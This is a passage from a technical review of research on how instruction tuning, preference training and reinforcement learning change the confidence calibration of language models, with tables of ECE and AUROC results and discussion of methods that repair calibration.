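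This effect is the opposite of what one might expect from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats its own answer as evidence, because it would have answered differently if it were unsure. That would be reasonable if the model had really chosen the answer, but in the main test the researchers chose the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 was similarly confident in answers that Michael and colleagues supplied as its own.

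The first row of the table shows that base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, as one might expect if they learn to state confidence by imitating people. Post-training made the calibration worse. This is compatible with the results of Tian and colleagues, who compared confidence signals within post-trained models and asked about answers the models had chosen themselves.

### Whether the damage depends on the measure

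Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and post-trained versions of models from six open-weight families on five multiple-choice tests. In several of their comparisons, post-training lowered ECE, including for OLMo 7B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses how a description continues.

They then changed how they measured calibration error and how they derived confidence. One method scored each option by the sum of the logits of all its words, another by its least likely token, and a third by the probability of its letter. Alongside ECE, they used static calibration error, which accounts for the confidence in every option. Where ECE had improved before, error now either increased or hardly changed. With the least likely token, four combinations still improved, by 1% to 6%. With option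 letters, static calibration error rose for every model on every test.

Oh and Hwang regard this last combination as the strictest and conclude that post-training consistently harms calibration. That combination avoids the problem caused by options that often share most of their words, but it relies on the letter format, in which base models do unusually well. The safer conclusion is that post-training reliably worsens the calibration of the probabilities of answer letters, while its effect on the probabilities of full answers depends on the model and the test.

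The order of the models by relative damage was almost the same on every test, with OLMo 7B always the most affected and Qwen2 72B the least. Oh and Hwang attribute this order to differences in post-training data and methods. Size may also contribute, because Llama 3 70B was usually among the least affected models and was less affected than Llama 3 8B on most tests. A relative measure also makes the damage look larger if the base model started with little error.

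Models that process images may be an exception. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested two sizes of LLaVA and one Qwen model on questions about pictures, before and after fine-tuning them to answer such questions. Calibration improved more often than it worsened. But the earlier versions were only partly trained for image input, so they are not equivalent to a finished base model answering text questions.

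### Whether the ranking survives

If post-training only inflates confidence, a user can correct it with a few labelled examples. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets with two prompt phrasings. Most were clearly overconfident. Their calibration error was not correlated with their accuracy ($r = -0.21$), but more accurate models had probabilities that better separated correct answers from wrong ones ($r = 0.83$).

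| | Accuracy | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |

The four models in the middle have similar accuracy, but their AUROCs range from 0.599 to 0.757. Families can therefore differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as in how confident they are overall. Rescaling the confidence scores would not remove most of the difference in AUROC.

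The surviving information was useful for deciding when a model should abstain. Plaut and colleagues used only 20 labelled questions per model to choose a threshold below which it would do so. With one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and minus two for a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 out of 100, and Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts information about uncertainty without erasing it. Their results partly support this, because the better chat models clearly retain a useful ranking. But they tested no base models, so they cannot show how much better the ranking was before post-training. They also ran the open-weight models with 4-bit quantization, which may have separately affected confidence.

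A researcher could look for lost information inside the model as well as in its output. Plaut and colleagues made a limited attempt at this by using the highest logit before the model converts its logits into probabilities. In 10 of the 12 open-weight models, this logit ranked answers less well than token confidence did, so it recovered little information that was missing from the probabilities.

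Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the 52-billion-parameter base model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. The training labels came from 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems. Because the training adjusted the whole model, the base model may have already contained usable information about which questions it could answer, or it may have easily learned to produce it. Fitting the same kind of predictor to a base model and its post-trained version, without adjusting either model, would show more directly whether post-training removes this information or only stops the model from expressing it.

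Retraining results also suggest that some of the damage is reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised training after reinforcement learning restored good calibration in a Qwen3 4B model, with an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. This does not prove that the information had survived reinforcement learning, because the model may have relearned when to be confident from the new examples.

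### Which stage does the damage

Zhu and colleagues followed one model, LLaMA 7B, through separate stages of post-training. They tuned it on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, using samples of the same size. After each of three passes through the data, they measured ECE on the same three tasks as for the Pythia models.

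Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration on all three tasks, and more passes over the training data worsened it further. Tuning on Alpaca worsened calibration more than tuning on OpenAssistant, which at first even improved it on MMLU. Zhu and colleagues suspect the difference arises because Alpaca's responses are too uniform. Calibration worsened less when the models were trained with LoRA, and further passes then changed expected calibration error (ECE) by only about 0.001.

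Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further damage to its calibration, even after three passes. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense name both instruction tuning and RLHF as causes of miscalibration, and in the Zephyr lineage the clear damage came with DPO. Zhu and colleagues' result is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because they started from a model that was already badly calibrated and used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which had also limited the damage from instruction tuning.

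Most before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the stages even this far. A developer's post-training may combine several rounds of instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, with different data in each, and researchers usually have only the base model and the final version. The six pairs show that Gemma 3 became much more overconfident than Llama 3.1 during post-training, but not whether Google's data, its rewards or the length of its training was responsible. They also don't rule out an influence from pretraining, because two equally well-calibrated base models could respond differently to the same post-training. Testing that would require giving the same post-training to base models from different families.

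## Controlled experiments on instruction tuning and preference training

Researchers who run post-training themselves can apply the same procedure to base models from different families. If they compare a model before and after a single stage of training, that stage must have caused any change in calibration. Such experiments are expensive, so the models in this section have at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tests are multiple choice.

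### The same instructions for three families

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) instruction-tuned base versions of Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and three sizes of Llama 3 on three public sets of requests and responses (Alpaca, OpenHermes and the Tulu 3 mixture). Reliability diagrams for MMLU showed more overconfidence after tuning. The same group's *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* repeated much of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and tested the models on translations of MMLU. The table gives that paper's ECE results for English and for Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data.

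| | Base | After Alpaca | After Tulu 3 | After OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 0.020 | 0.135 | 0.092 | 0.074 |
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.022 | 0.234 | 0.110 | 0.071 |
| Gemma 2 2B, English | 0.032 | 0.249 | 0.174 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B, Yoruba | 0.069 | 0.176 | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Yoruba | 0.068 | 0.141 | 0.110 | 0.240 |

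In English, ECE rose in all nine combinations of model and data, by 0.136 on average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar increase, 0.131, after developers' own post-training, so instruction tuning alone can raise ECE by about that much.

The damage to calibration depended on the combination of model and dataset. Of the datasets tested, OpenHermes did the least harm to Llama and Mistral but the most to Gemma. Gemma's lower accuracy does not explain this, because its ECE after OpenHermes was 66% of what it would have been if it had given the same answers with complete certainty, compared with 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Base models that start out about equally well calibrated can therefore differ greatly in calibration after training on the same examples.

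It is less clear that the model family is responsible. Gemma was also the smallest model, and the researchers chose the learning rate separately for each model. Results also varied between the group's two studies, which tried different learning rates. In the earlier study, Huang and colleagues measured an ECE on English MMLU of 0.341 for Gemma after Tulu 3, twice the figure in the later study, and 0.134 for Mistral after Alpaca, little more than half the later figure for that model.

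### Languages missing from the tuning data

The multilingual study concludes that tuning on widely used languages makes models more confident in all languages, even where accuracy hardly improves. For example, after Gemma was tuned on OpenHermes, its accuracy in Yoruba rose only from 27.6% to 29.6%, when guessing would give 25%. The entropy of its answers fell from 1.80 to 1.30 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four options were equally likely.

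The detailed results are more mixed than that conclusion. In Yoruba, Mistral's ECE fell slightly after tuning on two of the three datasets, and Llama's barely changed. In all nine combinations, ECE increased less in Yoruba than in English. On a harder test with up to ten options per question, Mistral's average ECE across 29 languages fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 after tuning on Tulu 3 or OpenHermes, because its accuracy improved. Tuning can make models overconfident in languages it never covered, but it does not always do so.

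### Feature diversity and label smoothing

Huang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning harms calibration by making a model's internal features less diverse. They borrow a bound that other researchers proved for models that match images with text. In simplified form, it says that

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{error on training data} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \text{other terms},$$

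where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. If two features carry nearly the same information, $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero and the bound becomes very large. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning reduces the diversity of features.

This explanation is weak because a large upper bound allows a large error but doesn't cause one, and Huang and colleagues did not measure feature diversity in their own models. The bound also applies to both classification error and calibration error, yet accuracy in the English results rose in eight of the nine combinations. It also doesn't imply that the error will be overconfidence.

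Their remedy, label smoothing, comes from image classification. In ordinary training, the target gives probability 1 to the token in the example and 0 to all others. Label smoothing takes a share $\beta$ of that probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary. If the example's token is $k^*$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}(k=k^*)+\frac{\beta}{K}\right]\ln p_k.$$

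With $\beta = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the target is 0.900001 for the example's token and 0.000001 for each of the others. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap between the top logit and the rest grows, but the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(0.900001/0.000001)$, or about 13.7, and rises beyond that. Huang and colleagues prove that the added term acts approximately as a linear penalty on the average gap.

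The table shows ECE on MMLU after tuning without and with smoothing, at $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE every time and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. It removed most of the calibration error with Tulu 3 and OpenHermes, but a good deal remained with Alpaca. It also lowered average ECE across languages, with exceptions. For Mistral tuned on Alpaca and tested in Amharic, ECE rose from 0.144 to 0.204 at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 0.321 at $\beta = 0.2$.

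Smoothing helped the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models less than the 8-billion one. Huang and colleagues explain this by the width of a model's last layer, $D$. A narrow layer limits the size of the logits, so it cannot concentrate probability on one token as sharply. The lowest entropy it can reach is roughly proportional to

$$|V|\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}},$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\rho$ depends on the size of the weights and activations. A small model with a large vocabulary therefore has less overconfidence for smoothing to remove. Gemma 2 2B does not fit this account, since it is narrow, has about 256,000 tokens and became the most overconfident of all. Huang and colleagues attribute this to softcapping, a function that Gemma 2 applies to its logits. But softcapping keeps logits from growing large, which should restrain confidence if it has any effect.

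### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied the next stage, preference training. They blame its effect on calibration on preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other and $\pi$ for the model's probabilities, collapse means that

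$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)} \;>\; P(y_w \succ y_l),$$

where the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$.

Suppose that share is 70%. A reward model fitted to such preferences learns a reward difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Under the formula for training with a KL penalty, a model that starts at 50/50 ends at exactly 70/30 if the penalty strength is 1, but above 99.9% if it is 0.1. A model that starts at 70/30 ends at 84% even with a strength of 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, lists missing regularization as the cause of preference collapse, but this example shows that a penalty alone does not prevent it.

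DPO creates a similar pressure. *Know When You're Wrong* points out that DPO rewards a model for making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, whatever the absolute probability of either. If each pair has only one preference label, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's grows.

Xiao and colleagues argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one of the letters A to D, whether or not that option is correct. Their evidence is that preference-trained models are overconfident on such questions. They did not train a comparison model without collapse, so the link between collapse and overconfidence remains a plausible inference.

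Their controlled experiments test ways to repair the calibration of finished models. They chose four that were poorly calibrated: a Tulu version of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The first three had been trained with DPO. The paper lists Vicuna as an RLHF model but describes its training as fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared, which is instruction tuning. Its ECE of 0.142 is therefore poor evidence about how preference training affects calibration.

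### Repair with and without a loss of accuracy

Xiao and colleagues also ask when training can restore calibration without making a model less accurate. They define a threshold $a^*$, the highest accuracy that a model of a given kind can reach with an ECE of zero. A model with accuracy $a$ below $a^*$ is in the calibratable regime, where it can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above $a^*$, in the non-calibratable regime, some calibration error is unavoidable. They prove that for any accuracy $a$, some model has a class-wise ECE (averaged over the answer options) of at most $2\,|a^*-a|$.

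Nobody knows the threshold for a real model. The name of the second regime is misleading because, as the earlier worked example showed, a model of any accuracy has an ECE of zero if every answer's confidence equals the model's overall accuracy. The threshold is therefore best understood as a limit on what a certain kind of training can achieve.

The researchers designed one method for each regime, and both train the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) is ordinary supervised training on the letter of the correct answer. Regularized CFT (RCFT) adds a penalty for miscalibration and also trains the model to predict the text of the question, which raises accuracy further. To calculate the penalty, RCFT sorts the training questions into bins by confidence and uses the accuracy in each bin as the target for the model's confidence in its top answer. It then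 updates the model and repeats these steps.

The table gives results on new questions from the same three datasets. The ECE covers the chosen answers only.

| | ECE before | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT | Accuracy before | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% | 64% | 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% | 45% | 60% |
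| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% | 66% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% | 65% | 83% |

CFT gave the lowest ECE for all four models and slightly raised accuracy, which supports the claim that preference-trained models can usually be recalibrated without losing accuracy. Its advantage over temperature scaling is less consistent. Temperature scaling did better on class-wise ECE for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in training, CFT was clearly better for OLMo and Mistral, about equal for Llama and slightly worse for Vicuna.

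RCFT's accuracy gains, 17 to 23 points, shrank to between 2 and 8 points on ARC-Challenge, so most of what the models learned was specific to the training datasets. Adding the calibration penalty barely changed the Llama model's ECE, which was 0.088 without it and 0.090 with it, and lowered accuracy from 90% to 83%. However, ECE fell from 85% to 54% of what it would have been if the model were always certain. Training on the penalty alone brought ECE to 0.0002 and accuracy to 25%, which is no better than guessing.

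### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Collapse affects token probabilities. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead examined why models are overconfident when they state how confident they are in their answers. It first compared two instruction-tuned models with versions that had also received preference training, one by DPO and one by proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. On a test of common-sense questions, the preference-trained versions gave mostly high confidence scores, while the earlier versions gave a wider range of scores.

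The researchers suspected the reward models, so they tested them on pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark where one response in each pair is known to be better. They added a request for a confidence from 0 to 10 to each prompt and attached a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) score to each response. In some comparisons, the two responses were identical except for the score. In others, the worse response had the high score and the better one had the low score. The table converts their counts to percentages.

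| | Chose the better response, no scores | Chose the high score, both copies of the better response | Chose the high score, both copies of the worse response | Chose the worse response when it had the high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| OpenRLHF reward model 8B | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

ArmoRM preferred a bad response with a high confidence score to the same response with a low score 87% of the time. This is a bias, whereas preferring high confidence in the better response is reasonable. A randomly chosen confidence score was enough to make ArmoRM choose the worse response in most pairs, although it had chosen correctly 92% of the time without the scores. The bias was much weaker in the Tulu model, which Leng and colleagues included because a DPO model implicitly defines a reward.

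They propose two corrections. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on responses with scores attached. If $R$ is the reward, $y_c$ the better response, $y_r$ the worse one, and $h$ and $l$ a high and a low score, the loss for each pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence in good responses and low confidence in bad ones. After this training, the OpenRLHF model chose the high score for the worse response 38% of the time instead of 94%, and its ability to choose the better response without scores hardly changed.

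The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from a response, computes the reward $\hat{r}$ for the rest, and compares this with a running average $\Delta$ of earlier rewards. With the confidence $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r}-\Delta)(s-0.5).$$

If the model stated a confidence of 0.9, a response that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8.

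Neither method needs an answer key, but neither gives the model a reason to state its exact chance of being right. The PPO-C reward is linear in $s$, so a model maximizes its reward by stating 1 if it expects its response to be above average and 0 otherwise. The Brier-based reward described earlier avoids this problem.

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using six datasets that included open-ended mathematics. The table shows average results across the six datasets when the models answered without reasoning first. The third row is a control that, like PPO-M, prompts the model for its confidence during training, but uses the original reward model.

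| | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Ordinary PPO did not reliably worsen calibration, contrary to the paper's claim. Across 24 comparisons, including runs with reasoning, ECE rose in 11 and fell in 13, partly because accuracy often improved. The reward model's bias had a larger effect on Llama when the training responses included a stated confidence that the reward model could reward.

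Both corrections lowered average ECE for both models with little or no loss of accuracy. They did little to improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and PPO-M made this slightly worse for Mistral. An adaptation of PPO-M to DPO improved the separation more, raising AUROC for a Mistral DPO model from 0.55 to 0.61. It also lowered the model's average ECE from 0.40 to 0.26.

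### Wrong levels and lost rankings

Preference collapse and reward-model bias can occur together because collapse raises token confidence, while a biased reward model raises stated confidence. Both should produce overconfidence, and both can reduce discrimination if the increase in confidence is uneven or reaches the top of the scale.

The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that much of the damage preference training does to token confidence is an error in its overall level. Fitting a single temperature removed 42% to 60% of the ECE in their four models. They did not report AUROC, so their experiments do not show whether preference training also made confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

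A reward model that rewards high stated confidence on every question should first raise all the confidence scores and then erase the differences between them. Leng and colleagues' control run shows both effects. Llama's AUROC fell on all six datasets after PPO, and on two of them it was exactly 0.5, as it would be if every answer had the same score.

A loss of feature diversity might also weaken discrimination, because a model needs distinct features to separate questions it is likely to get wrong from those it is likely to get right. Huang and colleagues tested only calibration. The success of label smoothing does not show whether discrimination weakened, because smoothing could lower confidence without restoring any information.

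*Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports a related effect of DPO on how often a model flags its own mistakes. When checking its work, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO, while two DPO-trained versions flagged 44.7% and 46.3%. The trained versions may have become worse at recognizing errors, or only less willing to flag any answer. The share of correct answers that each version wrongly flagged would help to distinguish these possibilities.

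These experiments also suggest how models from different developers could diverge in calibration after similar pretraining. Mistral's ECE in English was 0.234 after tuning on Alpaca and 0.071 after tuning on OpenHermes. Among reward models, the preference for confident bad responses ranged from 59% to 94%, and such differences can affect calibration. Leng and colleagues' control and PPO-M runs used the same starting model and training prompts and differed only in the reward model. Correcting the reward model lowered average ECE by about 0.08 in both Llama and Mistral.

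## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning and distillation

Training on verifiable rewards uses a program instead of a reward model to check answers, so it avoids any bias a reward model might have toward confident responses. It could still distort a language model's confidence, either through the algorithm that turns rewards into updates or because the reward doesn't depend on confidence. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family.

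### How GRPO can favour extreme probabilities

The most common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each question, and response $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group by computing an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight answers are right and the reward is 1 or 0, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

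Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, examined how dividing by the standard deviation affects calibration. They trained models to state the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is a proper scoring rule, so it should favour honest probabilities.

The division breaks this property. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half of a model's responses say 0.6 while the other half say 0.8. If the event happens, a response of 0.8 scores 0.144 above the group mean. If it doesn't, the response scores 0.347 below the mean. Without the division, the average advantage of saying 0.8 is

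$$0.7 \times 0.144 - 0.3 \times 0.347 \approx -0.003,$$

so training slightly favours 0.6. But the group's standard deviation is also 0.144 in the first case and 0.347 in the second. After the division, the advantage is +1 or −1, and its average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The extra penalty for misplaced confidence has disappeared, and the model learns to say 0.8. The same calculation then favours 0.9 over 0.8, and so on up the scale.

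For a stated probability $\hat{p}$ and a true probability $p$, Bereket and Leskovec derive the approximate average advantage

$$p\,\frac{r(\hat{p},1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{r(\hat{p},0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens (1) or does not (0). Once the predictions cluster above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$, so the division shrinks the second term, which contains the penalty for overconfidence.

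They tested this in a simulation and on a real task. The simulation had 20 categories of event, each with its own true probability. In the real task, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in a cell.

| | ECE, simulation | AUROC, simulation | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
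| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the simulation, GRPO pushed every prediction to 0.01 or 0.99, the ends of the permitted scale. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the extreme predictions. The difference on the gene task may be somewhat overstated. Bereket and Leskovec chose the best checkpoint for the other algorithms, but for GRPO they used a checkpoint from equally late in training, after its reward on held-out questions had begun to fall.

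The reward in these experiments scored probabilities, so the result does not by itself explain overconfidence after ordinary training on right-or-wrong rewards. With a fixed answer key, the division multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same factor. This changes how much each question counts, but training still favors right answers over wrong ones.

### Rewards for correctness alone

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

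They do not name the confidence signal behind these figures. They say they measured it on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The trained model got at most 43% of these right, so a mean confidence of 0.98 would imply an ECE of at least 0.55. The reported ECE is lower for both signals they measured, at 0.37 for token confidence and 0.52 for stated confidence. The rise in mean confidence may therefore have been measured on other questions, or confidence may have been calculated in another way.

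Their averages over five mathematics tests identify the signal. The fourth column compares each ECE with the ECE of a model that gives the same answers with 100% confidence.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Share of ECE if always certain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 61% | 0.796 |
| Token confidence, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 63% | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 81% | 0.609 |
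| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 87% | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both signals, but only because the model made fewer mistakes to be overconfident about. Calibration became slightly worse relative to complete certainty, and both signals became worse at ranking answers.

Ma and colleagues emphasize a different measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token confidence and fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By their formula, this measure cannot exceed ECE, but ECE for token confidence was 0.248 after training, so they must have calculated the measure differently.

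*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 common-sense questions and measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter. GRPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.168 to 0.148 while accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.8%. A model that was completely certain of every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and the trained model moved closer to that level, with its ECE rising from 86% to 91% of its error rate.

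The researchers' explanation is that a reasoning model has usually reached its conclusion by the time it writes its answer letter, so the letter only repeats that conclusion. Before GRPO, they sampled 64 responses to each common-sense question. In 98% to nearly 100% of them, depending on the model, the letter had a probability above 0.99. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so it had almost no responses with lower-probability letters to reinforce.

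Supervised training on the same questions reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE to 0.060. The supervised models answered without reasoning, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training method with that of the answer format.

### Ranking under GRPO

The drop in AUROC that Ma and colleagues found could mean that the model became worse at recognizing hard questions, or worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, isolated the second possibility by comparing only responses to the same question. They measured confidence as the average log-probability per token over the whole response.

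When the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math were trained with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, accuracy rose but AUROC fell. On the 2025 AIME questions, the smaller model finished with an AUROC of 0.63 and the larger one with 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Removing the division fixed the overconfidence in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, but it does not protect the ranking that AUROC measures when the reward depends only on correctness.

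Their explanation starts from pairs of responses. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability of a response, GRPO without the division follows the slope of

$$\bigl(\ell(o_1)-\ell(o_2)\bigr)\,(r_1-r_2),$$

averaged over pairs. Widening the difference between a right and a wrong response therefore earns as much when the pair is already in the correct order as when it isn't. Suppose one correctly ordered pair gains 3 units while two others lose 1 unit each and flip into the wrong order. The objective rises, but AUROC falls.

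This proves that GRPO is not guaranteed to improve the ranking, but it doesn't prove that GRPO must make the ranking worse. Wang, Lou and colleagues attribute the observed decline to sharpening, in which right and wrong responses both become more probable. They replaced the objective with one that gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order. With the new objective, AUROC on the same AIME questions was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger one, and average accuracy was about as high as with GRPO.

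### Rewards for calibration

A developer can instead pay the model for being calibrated. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier-based reward described earlier, correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

$$r = y - (c-y)^2$$

They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A right answer with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81.

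Some proper scoring rules can reward wrong answers here. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would earn more, zero, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The squared penalty is bounded, so the 50% answer still earns 0.25 on average.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on either mathematics or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so the model would often have reason to be unsure.

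| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics, correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

After training on correctness alone, the HotpotQA model had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, as it would if it claimed complete certainty every time. The token probabilities of its answers still carried information about which answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.72. On mathematics, where the reasoning settles the answer before the model states it, the AUROC of the token probabilities was only 0.52.

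### Whether RLCR costs accuracy

RLCR lost less than a point of accuracy in these runs. Three other groups, including Ma and colleagues, compared their own methods with it and drew less favourable conclusions. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a severe loss of capability. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off between accuracy and ECE when the weight of the squared error is changed. The most recent study, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), found no loss.

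| Study | Model and test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | DeepSeek-trained Qwen 7B, mathematics | 62.1% | 61.0% |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, science | 74.5% | 65.8% |
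| Zhang and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B, science | 59.7% | 53.4% |

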